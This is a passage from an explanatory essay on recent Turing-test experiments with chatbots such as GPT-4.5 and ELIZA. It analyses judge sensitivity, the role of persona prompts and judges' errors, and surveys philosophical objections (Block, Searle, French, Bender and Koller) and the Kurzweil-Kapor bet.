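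The third step needs an explanation of why a judge would accept a poor imitation. Judges may not be paying attention, and click at random or say "human" by default, or they may focus on the wrong things, such as spelling. A judge who picks at random between a person and a machine is right half the time, however bad the machine is, but one who takes typing errors as proof of humanity can be wrong nearly every time if the machine makes errors and the person doesn't.

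### Separating skill from a habit of saying "human"

In a two-party test, a trusting judge raises the pass rates of both people and machines. This tendency to favour one verdict is called response bias. Sensitivity, or *d′*, which Zhao and colleagues used for written answers, corrects for it. For a two-party test, the formula is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of human witnesses whom judges call human and *F* is the share of machine witnesses they call human. In "Human or Not?", these shares were 73% and 40%, which *z* converts to 0.61 and −0.25, so *d′* is about 0.87.

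Players with this same sensitivity could have produced very different pass rates. Trusting players who called 90% of real people human would have passed the bots about 66% of the time, while suspicious players who called only half of real people human would have passed the bots about 19% of the time. A pass rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a machine imitates people unless it is compared with how often the same players call real people human.

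The table applies the formula to the pass rates from the two-party studies:

| Witness and study | "Human" verdicts for people | "Human" verdicts for the machine | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21's bots, "Human or Not?" | 73% | 40% | 0.87 |
| ELIZA, public game | 66% | 22% | 1.18 |
| Best GPT-4 prompt, public game | 66% | 49.7% | 0.42 |
| ELIZA, 2024 experiment | 67% | 22% | 1.21 |
| GPT-3.5, 2024 experiment | 67% | 50% | 0.44 |
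| GPT-4, 2024 experiment | 67% | 54% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o, student replication | 71% | 77% | −0.19 |

An unbiased judge would be right about 73% of the time with a sensitivity of 1.21, and about 57% of the time with a sensitivity of 0.34. The value for GPT-4o is slightly negative because judges called it human more often than they called real people human. These figures pool all the judges, which tends to understate a typical judge's skill when some are trusting and others suspicious. But pooling affects ELIZA's figure as much as GPT-4's, so it can't explain the large gap between them.

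There is also little sign that judges said "human" by default. In "Human or Not?", about 60% of partners seem to have been human, and about 60% of players' verdicts were "human". In the public game at turingtest.live, players leaned towards answering "machine". Jones and Bergen suggest that players assumed few people were online or strongly disliked the idea of being deceived.

Sensitivity (*d′*) also helps explain the results of some tactics in "Human or Not?". Very polite players identified people more accurately than average but bots less accurately. Their *d′* was 0.93, slightly above the 0.87 for all players, so they were about as good as everyone else at telling people from bots and just said "human" more often. Rude players had a *d′* of 1.06, so their better results didn't come only from favoring one answer.

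The link between expertise and accuracy looks less secure after the same check. In the public game, interrogators who said they knew more about language models gave more accurate verdicts. But 83% of the analysed games had a machine witness, so anyone who said "machine" more often would have scored better without being more perceptive. When Jones and Bergen gave each interrogator a *d′* score, they found no significant link with knowledge or any other background factor. They describe the results as essentially unchanged, although the effect of knowledge had been significant in the first analysis. The second analysis was also rough, because almost half of the participants had played only one game, and a person's *d′* can't be estimated from a single verdict.

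### How many judges could have been guessing?

ELIZA's score makes it possible to put a rough limit on inattention in the three-party games. The calculation below is an illustration, not a result from the experiments. Suppose that a share *g* of judges pick a witness at random and the rest pay attention. If attentive judges choose a particular machine with probability *w*, its win rate will be:

win rate = 50% × *g* + *w* × (1 − *g*)

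If no attentive judge ever picks ELIZA, *w* is zero and guessers account for its entire 23% win rate. Half of the guessers would pick ELIZA, so 46% of all judges must have been guessing. Even on this very pessimistic view of the participants, guessers would have contributed only 23 points of GPT-4.5's 73% win rate. The other 50 points would have to come from the 54% of judges who were paying attention, so those judges must have chosen GPT-4.5 over a real person about 93% of the time.

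The more judges the skeptic dismisses as careless, the more convincing GPT-4.5 must have been to the rest. The same holds less strongly for the 15-minute games, where ELIZA's 17% would imply that 34% of judges were guessing and that the rest chose GPT-5 about 64% of the time.

The pessimistic assumption that everyone who picked ELIZA was guessing is probably false. ELIZA won 27% of the five-minute games with Prolific workers, so under that assumption about 55% of the workers were guessing. If all the others had chosen GPT-4.5, it would have won at most 73% of its games, but it won 76%. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that some of the people who picked ELIZA had a reason.

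Inattention is a better explanation for scores near 50%. ELIZA's 22% pass rate means that at most 44% of judges in the 2024 two-party experiment were guessing. If that many were, the attentive judges called real people human about 80% of the time and GPT-4 about 57% of the time. Their sensitivity would have been 0.68, twice the figure in the table. But given an equal mix of people and GPT-4, they would still have been right only about 62% of the time, compared with 56.5% for all judges.

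"Human or Not?" had no weak program for comparison, so careless players could account for more of its errors. Players mistook people for bots in 27% of the games with a human partner, so up to 54% of players could have been guessing at random. If that many were, the bots would have fooled only about 28% of the attentive players.

Two other results from turingtest.live are hard to explain if many players weren't paying attention. Jones and Bergen found that when the witness was a machine, confident interrogators were more often right, which wouldn't happen if they had picked both their verdict and their confidence at random. The pass rates of different GPT-4 witnesses also ranged from 6% to 49.7%, and players who weren't reading the messages could not have told one prompt from another.

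### When attentive judges follow the wrong clues

Judges who rejected ELIZA in the 2024 experiment mostly said that its replies were unnatural or that it ignored the context. This shows that they read its answers, but not that they could tell a coherent machine from a person. Jones and Bergen accept that a critic could always ask for a tougher comparison than ELIZA.

The ideal comparison would be a chatbot that converses poorly but has a convincing persona. If it did as well as GPT-4.5, style would explain nearly all of GPT-4.5's success. Nobody has included such a chatbot in a large three-party test, but Rahimov and colleagues came close when they gave a persona prompt to a very small language model. The model did considerably better with the persona but still fooled only 9 of the 31 judges who had five minutes, a real person for comparison and a bonus for a correct verdict.

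Coherence alone wasn't enough. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without a persona and 73% with one. The best results came from coherent models with a persona, so able machines and misled judges both seem to have contributed.

Jones and Bergen can answer the gullibility objection by pointing out that every three-party game includes a real person. A judge who readily sees chat partners as human will see both witnesses that way, so gullibility alone gives the machine no advantage. To win, the machine has to seem more human than a person who is trying to convince the same judge at the same time.

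Having judges compare a chatbot with a real person answers well the claim that people will accept anything as human, but does little to answer the claim that they look at the wrong things. A judge who trusts typing errors will pick whichever witness makes more of them, even if the other is a real person who types carefully. GPT-4.5's score is direct evidence that some clues misled judges, since judges who used only sound or useless clues would have found the real person at least half the time.

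Judges' explanations suggest what misled them. In the 2024 experiment, their main reasons for a "human" verdict were an informal or human-like tone, plausible answers, and mistakes in spelling or grammar. The tone and the mistakes are matters of style, and the persona prompt explicitly asked for both. The Finnish judges who relied on style were wrong more often than right, and Zhao and colleagues' judges overlooked punctuation that would have exposed GPT-5. Interrogators in the 2024 experiment who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time, compared with about 60% across all games, although this is only a correlation.

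The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* reports a similar reading by Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who assesses manipulation risks for the EU's AI Office. He found it "a bit ironic" that a system able to write pages of well-organised text has to hide that skill in order to pass as human, and concluded that the bar for seeming human was probably lower than most people had expected. Jones told UC San Diego that it is "relatively easy" to prompt the models to be indistinguishable from people. That may be true for someone with a good prompt to copy, but in the public game only one of 45 witnesses got near 50%, and the runner-up reached 39%.

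Chatbot designers have also made the test easier to pass by choosing characters whose mistakes judges will excuse. Eugene Goostman, a 2014 chatbot, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced 33% of the judges. Jannai and colleagues note the criticism that this character invited judges to forgive its mistakes and the gaps in its knowledge. The young, careless character that Jones and Bergen gave their models also makes poor answers easier to excuse. But GPT-4.5 had to conceal some of its abilities, while Goostman needed excuses for its limitations, so the critics' explanation of Goostman's score works less well for GPT-4.5.

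"The ELIZA effect" is also probably the wrong name for the mistake. Judges usually picked the real person over GPT-4o and over GPT-4.5 without its persona. Fluent models without a persona should have done very well if people took a program for human simply because it answered in human-like words, but fluent, helpful prose counted against them. Unlike Weizenbaum's early users, the judges knew what chatbots usually sound like and looked for it, which worked unless the chatbot had been told to sound different.

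An experiment could test how much of GPT-4.5's advantage came from style by using software to correct the spelling, capitals and punctuation in both witnesses' messages before the judge saw them. If GPT-4.5's score then fell to its level without a persona, the persona would have worked mostly by changing how the model typed. If the score stayed near 50%, what the model said must also have been convincing. None of the studies so far has included this test.

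### Why ELIZA sometimes did better than language models

ELIZA's results seem to count against the Turing test. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o in the five-minute three-party games, and better than every GPT-3.5 witness and several GPT-4 witnesses in the public game. Jones and Bergen concede that this somewhat supports the view that the test is not a sensitive measure of intelligence.

The ranking is weak evidence. The best GPT-3.5 witness passed in 20% of its 79 games, two points below ELIZA, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Neither GPT-3.5 in the public game nor GPT-4o without a persona was well disguised, and judges easily identified both as machines. With a refined prompt in the 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5 reached 50% while ELIZA stayed at 22%.

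Jones and Bergen offer three reasons why some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human. Modern chatbots are usually talkative and helpful, and ELIZA is neither. It rarely states a fact, so it seldom says anything plainly false. And some interrogators thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI model. Some also considered it too rude to be an AI, since a program that ignores a question and answers with another one can seem rude.

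These judges decided they were talking to a difficult person because they expected a modern machine to do better, not because the words charmed them into seeing a mind, as in the usual account of ELIZA. The same thing happened in "Human or Not?", where players often took a bot's nonsense for a human joke. Even bots that used stock chatbot phrases like "As an AI language model" passed as human about 32% of the time, because so many human players typed the same phrases for fun.

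If this kind of second-guessing drives ELIZA's score, it should be more common among people who have played before and know what the better bots are like. There is slight evidence of this in the public game. ELIZA passed in 15% of interrogators' first games and about 24% of later ones. The less convincing GPT-4 witnesses mostly showed the opposite pattern. For example, the GPT-4 witness with AI21's prompt passed in 32% of first games but 21% overall. But only 39 interrogators met ELIZA in their first game, so its apparent rise could be chance.

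ELIZA is therefore a useful check on attention but a poor measure of the ELIZA effect, although Jones and Bergen included it partly to measure that effect. Its 22% includes people who clicked at random, people who found it convincing, and people who overthought their answer. The experiments don't separate these groups, so the share who fell for ELIZA in Weizenbaum's sense may be much smaller.

### People mistaken for machines

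Judges also make the opposite mistake of taking a human for a machine. This is sometimes called the confederate effect, because organisers of the Loebner Prize called their hidden human players confederates. At the 2003 contest, held at the University of Surrey, each of the two confederates received the rating "definitely a machine" from two judges.

Judges in the recent tests often mistook real people for machines. They did so in 27% of games in "Human or Not?", 34% in the public game and 33% in the 2024 experiment. In the public game, they were significantly more likely to be wrong about a person than about ELIZA, which they took for human only 22% of the time. If judges were simply too quick to take their chat partners for human, they would rarely mistake real people for machines.

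People who failed to convince the judges failed for much the same reasons as the language models. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, interrogators who said "machine" most often complained that the witness was forcing a persona, was too informal or had no personality. These complaints came up in games with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and real people. Jannai and colleagues found that very polite players passed as human only 69.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for players who were rude or vulgar. Rudeness was a partly valid clue, since it raised the pass rate of real people more than that of bots, but it left polite people at a disadvantage.

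These mistakes also help machines in a three-party test, where a machine often only has to seem as human as the real witness. Other judges would make the same mistakes in short text chats, because a witness has no way to prove that a human is typing.

Jones and Bergen expect judges to mistake more real people for machines as their opinion of chatbots improves. That is plausible, but their figures don't yet show such a trend. Judges recognized human witnesses as human slightly more often in the later studies than in the public game. The studies drew on different groups of people, and all of them began after ChatGPT had changed what people expect from machines.

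## Does passing show intelligence or understanding?

A machine that imitates people perfectly still might not be intelligent or understand what it writes. Philosophers have argued over this since 1950. Their best arguments show that a conversation can't prove intelligence, but they don't show that it is worthless as evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on what the judges ask and what else could have produced the answers. By that standard, the recent passes are fairly weak evidence.

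### Turing's argument from other minds

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, taken strictly, this standard rules out other people as well, because no one can be certain that a machine or a person thinks without being that machine or person. He wrote that people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about this forever. He expected Jefferson to accept the imitation game rather than doubt that other people think.

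Turing had a demanding conversation in mind. In his example, an examiner questions a witness who has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day." The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day," which would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Each question builds on the last answer, so a machine that played back a recording of someone reading a sonnet would soon fail.

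In *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, published in The New Atlantis, Halpern argues that people credit one another with thought because they are human, not because of how they converse. Aaronson's *Alan Turing, moralist* quotes his claim that talking to someone may reveal the quality of their thought, "but not whether he is a thinking being at all".

Turing is right about how people behave, and they have good reason to behave that way. Someone who hears a stranger describe a headache can assume that the words have much the same cause as their own complaints, because the two have similar brains and bodies. A language model, however, was trained on text by people who had headaches, so it would describe one convincingly whether or not it felt anything. Turing's argument still requires the skeptic to say which difference between the person and the machine matters, and why.

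### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether a machine is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers. He used ELIZA to illustrate the problem of gullible judges, then set that problem aside by removing the judge. He considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, and described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

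Block's machine stores every conversation that two people could type in an hour, provided one side's replies are all sensible. A large team of programmers has written these conversations in advance, perhaps by working out what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator then types C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B, C, and it continues this way for the whole hour.

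The replies would be as good as Aunt Bertha's, but according to Block the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other, so that his games look brilliant until someone notices how he does it.

### How large the table would have to be

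The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block himself estimated roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations for an hour-long test. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) calculated the longest test a table could pass before it ran out of space.

English is predictable enough that each new character carries only about one bit of information, as much as a coin toss. A text of *n* characters can therefore go in about 2ⁿ plausible ways. Four questions of 50 characters each come to 200 characters, and the number of possible conversations is:

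2²⁰⁰ = (2¹⁰)²⁰ ≈ (10³)²⁰ = 10⁶⁰

This counts only what the interrogator might type, since the table needs just one reply to each question. One bit per character is also a cautious figure. Shieber starts from a published upper estimate of 1.75 bits, which would give about 10¹⁰⁵ conversations. Even if each of the 10⁶⁰ entries took one bit, and a cubic centimetre held a trillion bits, the table would fill about a billion trillion Earths. In a typical five-minute game in San Diego, an interrogator asked one witness about four questions.

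Shieber assumes that people speak 200 words a minute, or about 16.7 characters a second. The table below gives his limits and converts them into characters, which is the better measure for typed chats because people type more slowly than they talk:

| Storage available | Longest spoken test | Characters of questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole universe, at the highest density Shieber considers | 37 seconds | 610 |
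| The same density, but near enough for signals to arrive in time | 27 seconds | 450 |
| A sphere one mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds | 94 |

The limit hardly depends on the size of the universe. If the universe were ten times older, and so ten times wider, the 37-second limit would grow by just 0.6 seconds, because every extra character doubles the size of the table. The 27-second limit allows for the speed of light, since a reply stored a billion light-years away would arrive too late.

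Shieber concludes in a blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that a memorizing machine could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds". That fits the store with a one-mile radius, which couldn't cover even two 50-character questions. Conversations at typing speed last longer. A table the size of the universe, which nobody will build, could handle about 12 such questions, as many as interrogators usually asked in the 15-minute games.

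### What Shieber's reply leaves of Block's point

Block replied that he was disputing a claim about what intelligence is, and that one conceivable exception refutes such a claim, even if that exception is physically impossible. If his opponents amend their definition to exclude machines that need an impossibly large memory, they have accepted that the inner workings matter, which is what he set out to show.

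In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) concedes that Block is right in principle and offers a statistical proof instead of a logical one. A store of replies with a one-mile radius could hold about 10²⁸ of the 10⁶⁰ possible four-question conversations. If an interrogator picked one of the 10⁶⁰ at random, the probability that the machine had stored it would be about 1 in 10³². A machine that answers sensibly throughout therefore almost certainly isn't looking its answers up. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and says that another argument against the test might still succeed.

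Many real interrogators, however, ask predictable questions, such as where the witness is from and how their day is going, and a programmer can prepare for these. Block suggested a hybrid that would store a modest set of conversations and use ELIZA's tricks for everything else. It would only have to do as well as a bored or distracted person. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) rules out this version because the table must be exhaustive and not depend on vaguely imagined tricks. That is fair in a debate about definitions, but a judge who sticks to small talk can't tell whether the witness is such a hybrid.

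Language models are not tables of conversations. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable values, which take up 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. That is enough for a table covering about 43 characters of questions, so the model couldn't store a reply to every plausible 50-character opening, let alone a whole game. Models memorise some passages of their training text, but they must construct most of their replies in a conversation.

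Block wouldn't call such a model unintelligent merely because people had built it. He allowed that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own. His table lacks "richness" in how it processes information, though he admitted that he couldn't say exactly what that was. His argument shows that the way a model works matters, but neither it nor a transcript can establish whether GPT-4.5 works in the right way.

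In a talk from about 1951, which Gonçalves quotes, Turing said that arranging a machine's experiences to produce a result fixed in advance would be "a gross form of cheating", almost like hiding a man inside the machine. Part of this objection applies to persona prompts, because GPT-4.5's score partly reflected the social knowledge of the people who wrote its persona.

### Searle's room

John Searle's objection, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), applies to every computer program. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People push slips of Chinese writing through a slot. The man matches the shapes against his rules, copies out other shapes and pushes them back. To the people outside, the answers read like a native speaker's, but the man understands none of them. A computer running a program also just follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle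 concludes that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and still not understand a word of Chinese.

It is hard to picture a man doing a language model's computation by hand. LLaMa needs roughly two steps of arithmetic for each of its 405 billion parameters to write one token, so a man doing one step a second would take more than 25,000 years per token. This is a reason to distrust an intuition about a man with a book when the process is so much larger, though it doesn't refute Searle.

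Shieber thinks Searle's premise is an article of faith, "too woolly to argue against". He says intelligence could be like a cold, where someone can have all the symptoms without the germ, or like fluency in Italian, where anyone who speaks it perfectly for an hour must be fluent. Searle has to treat understanding like the cold. He would deny that a program understands however many games it won, so the scores of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 can't count for or against his view.

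### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a language model trained only on form has nothing from which to learn meaning. They define form as the visible marks of a language, and meaning as the link between those marks and what a speaker wants to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which words tend to follow which, but it has never seen the things the words describe. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. They accept that the octopus might pass for the islander in chat about daily life, because such messages are mostly social and only have to be coherent. But when the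 other islander, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no idea what to suggest.

The Turing-test results are therefore compatible with their argument. Most judges made small talk, and the octopus would also do well at that. The bear example is less convincing now, since chatbots routinely give sensible advice about practical problems. Anyone who says chatbots do this without understanding needs a reason other than poor answers.

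The argument also applies only to systems trained purely on text. That describes LLaMa-3.1-405B fairly well, but OpenAI trained GPT-4o on images and sound too. Developers also adjust their chatbots using people's ratings of the answers, which gives the models some indirect information about whether a statement is true or useful.

Jones and Bergen note that several philosophers think models may meet the conditions for meaning. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) start from theories on which an inner state represents something if it carries information about that thing and exists because carrying that information was useful. They argue that training on human ratings can create such states, since it favors whatever helps a model be accurate about the world.

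Jumbly Grindrod (2024) separates what words mean from the speaker's state of mind. A person who knows almost nothing about Aristotle can still refer to him by using a name that others have established, and a model's words might have meaning in the same way. Ellie Pavlick (2023) argues that it is too early to rule out meaning in language models, because researchers are still finding out what the models' internal states represent. These arguments allow that a model could understand language, but they don't show that any model does, and they don't depend on a Turing test.

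### French's subcognitive questions

Robert French thought the test was too hard. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he argued that an interrogator could always expose a machine that hadn't lived a human life by asking about associations that people have without knowing why. For instance, the interrogator could ask the witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal. The interrogator would put the same questions to a sample of people before the test, then see which witness's ratings were closer to the sample's.

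French assumed that a machine could acquire these associations only by experiencing the world as people do. Language models weaken that assumption, because people leave traces of their associations in what they write. Ordinary questions about human experience may also have become less useful for identifying machines. Jones and Bergen report that interrogators who asked such questions in the 2024 experiment were right 75% of the time, but that the questions were among the least effective in the five-minute three-party games. The two experiments used different formats and models, though, and a question about someone's childhood isn't a subcognitive question in French's sense.

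Other results support French's view. GPTZero identified most of the machines from the statistics of their wording, even when a persona had fooled the judges. Subtle differences remained, as French expected, but the judges didn't find them in five minutes of chatting. They had no survey results to compare answers with, so their failure doesn't refute his claim that a prepared interrogator would succeed. GPTZero's success also doesn't show that such differences will always remain.

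If French is right, an intelligent machine could fail simply because it hadn't lived as a human, so failing wouldn't prove that a machine lacks intelligence. The objection matters less when a machine passes. Turing had already made the same point about the complaint that his game was unfair to machines.

### A pass as probabilistic evidence

Jones and Bergen take a moderate position, citing Graham Oppy and David Dowe's *The Turing Test* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this view, passing is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence, but it can be evidence of it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often an unintelligent machine would also pass.

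Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a machine is intelligent, or odds of 1 to 4. If intelligent machines pass 80% of the time and unintelligent ones 40%, a pass doubles the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. If harder questions cut the pass rate of unintelligent machines to 5%, a pass multiplies the original odds by 16, and the probability rises to 80%. These numbers are invented, but they show why passing an examination like Turing's would be much better evidence of intelligence than passing a test based on small talk.

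The recent tests seem closer to the weaker case. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when it received a persona. The model was the same in both conditions, so much of the difference in score must come from something other than its intelligence.

The test still has some use. Jones and Bergen recommend weighing it alongside other evidence, such as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. A model may do well on a benchmark because it has seen similar problems in training, whereas an interrogator can follow up on any answer and look for weaknesses. But benchmarks can test reasoning that few interrogators ask about.

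Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test is fundamentally a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. In 1950, a lack of intelligence may have seemed the main thing that would give a machine away. Computers have since become very good at arithmetic and chess, so other differences from people now matter more. In the three-party games, some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who picked a witness as the human because that witness didn't know something.

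## Did the skeptics move the goalposts?

Enthusiasts suspect that skeptics redefine intelligence every time a machine succeeds at something, because so many people began saying that the Turing test mainly measures humanlikeness only after machines passed it. Skeptics reply that the enthusiasts declared victory on an easy version of the test. The best-known skeptics had rejected the test, or demanded a much harder one, years or decades before GPT-4, which settles much of the dispute. But some objections to the recent results are new, and a few would rule out almost any machine.

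### The AI effect

The AI effect is people's tendency to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. A popular version of the complaint is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. In *Machines Who Think* (2004), the historian Pamela McCorduck called the effect an "odd paradox", because AI researchers lose credit for each problem they solve and are left with only the unsolved ones.

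The standard example of moving the goalposts is chess, which had long been seen as a sign of thinking. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said the machine had won by brute force. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) extends the charge to the Turing test. Deni Ellis Béchard, who wrote it, reports a friend's view that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike, and adds that GPT-4.5's pass barely made the news. The friend is probably right, but first impressions are a poor standard because ELIZA also made a strong one.

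Turing had noticed the psychology behind the AI effect by 1948. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026), that we are little tempted to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. He added that one person might therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, would not.

The AI effect isn't always a mistake. Many people assumed that playing chess well took general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so they were right to stop treating chess as a sign of it. The charge of moving the goalposts also applies only to someone who accepted a standard and dropped it when a machine met it. If one philosopher trusted the Turing test in 1980 and a different one dismisses it in 2025, opinion seems to have shifted even though neither changed their mind.

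### A program that fooled half its judges in 1991

The Loebner Prize was the first actual contest that skeptics could object to. Hugh Loebner offered $100,000 and a gold medal for the first program that judges couldn't tell from a person, and a smaller annual prize for the most human-like entry. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991, where Shieber was a referee.

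The prize committee saw no chance that a program could pass Turing's test, so it made the test easier. Each program or person would discuss only one topic, and judges had to chat naturally, without "trickery or guile". The ten judges came from the general public and had no special knowledge of computers. They spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people.

Five of the ten judges took the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, for a human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so nonsensical replies fit the topic. Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then asking the same question several times, but the rules prohibited both.

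Shieber called Weintraub's strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program by Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. In a 1972 experiment, psychiatrists who read transcripts couldn't tell PARRY from real patients, who also gave evasive and irrelevant answers. Weizenbaum mocked the result by announcing that a typewriter with no computer attached was a model of a patient who never responds.

The judges as a group still ranked both people above all six programs, and broken equipment may have caused some of their errors. Judges knew that at least two of their partners were human, and the fault left exactly two people in the contest. A judge who mistook one of them for a computer therefore had to call a computer human to reach two. The organiser, Robert Epstein, counted two cases in which this could have happened. Three judges mistook a woman who discussed Shakespeare for a computer, at least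 one of them in the belief that no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

Shieber concluded that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful result. He wrote that people are easily fooled, especially when the rules forbid them to look for the trick. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who led the prize committee, had warned in 1985 that limits on the judges' questions lead people to drastically overestimate programs. Weizenbaum was also on the committee, and a reporter found him "disturbed" by how easily the programs had fooled people.

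Loebner replied that the contest measured the state of the art, according to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016). The organisers later dropped the limit on topics. *Human-Computer Conversation* reports that the 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) reported that nobody had yet won the full prize.

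In 1995, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford went further than Shieber, writing that passing the test was not a sensible aim for AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made a similar objection in their AI textbook, observing that aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines that fly so much like pigeons that they fool other pigeons. *The Turing Deception* (Noever and Ciolino, 2022) quotes this objection from the textbook's 2003 edition.

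The textbooks also help explain why the public expected more from a pass. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, notes that virtually every AI textbook treats the Turing test as an important topic, yet reports of programs passing it have had little effect on researchers. A reader who knew the test only as AI's famous goal could reasonably feel that someone had changed the goal.

### Eugene Goostman and the tests meant to replace Turing's

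Eugene Goostman, a chatbot with the persona of a 13-year-old, fooled 33% of the judges at a 2014 event run by the University of Reading. Its developer called the victory a milestone. Critics objected to the short conversations and the 30% threshold for passing, and Noever and Ciolino also mention complaints about predefined questions and topics.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded in *The New Yorker* that the result revealed mainly how easily we can fool others. When he asked Goostman whether it read that magazine, it claimed to have read so many books that it couldn't remember which. A 2012 analysis had already listed such ploys, including changing the subject, asking questions and occasionally joking. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus quotes his *New Yorker* article at length to show that he held the same view before language models could converse well.

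In 2014 Marcus also described a test that would impress him, a "comprehension challenge" in which a program watches a television show it has never seen and answers questions about it, such as who is lying to whom and why. Nobody has fully carried out the test, which Marcus estimates would cost $25 million to $50 million. The questions would have to be new each time, because viewers publish analyses within hours of a broadcast.

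In 2016, Marcus, Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso edited a special issue of *AI Magazine* on alternatives to the Turing test. One alternative was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque had proposed in 2011. The program reads sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and has to say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. A program can't do well on this test by changing the subject or posing as a child.

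By 2019, language models with extra training on such sentences were answering more than 90% of them correctly. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a review Marcus later co-wrote, accepted that the models had beaten the test but not that they had acquired human common sense. The charge of moving goalposts has more force here than with the Turing test, since skeptics had promoted the Winograd challenge as a remedy for the Turing test's faults. In their defence, they admitted the defeat openly. They had also learned that a model could find the right answers through patterns the test's designers hadn't expected to be enough.

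### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor agreed on a harder version of the Turing test, and Kurzweil bet Kapor that a computer would pass it by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

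A committee of three chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they name, fill two of the committee's seats and together pick the third member. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours each, which adds up to 24 hours of interviews in a trial. Everyone may invent a life story. The computer passes if it meets two conditions:

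1. At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
2. When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

The length of the interviews makes this a demanding test, but three judges are very few. Suppose that each judge, independently of the others, would take a certain computer for a human only 20% of the time. The chance that at least two of the three do so is:

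3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

A session has at least three trials, and the published rules don't say how many the computer must win. If one were enough, even this unconvincing computer would meet the first condition in about 28% of three-trial sessions, though it would fail the second condition in some of them. The committee may write more detailed rules, and it would be wise to settle this before anyone holds a session.

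Kurzweil could have claimed an early win in 2014 but declined. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found Goostman lacking, published a transcript to show why, and expected a long period of dubious claims. He was holding his own side to the stricter standard, which is good evidence that skeptics didn't invent it to avoid losing. On the later *Ray Kurzweil* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he still gave 2029 as the year computers would pass.

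The bet appears to be open as of October 2026, and no published test seems to have given judges two hours with each candidate. Forecasters favor Kurzweil. In October 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus (2022) showed an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's test before 2030. Traders on a prediction market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, put his chances at 60% in July 2025. The market pays out only if the foundation announces that he has won, which may explain part of the gap.

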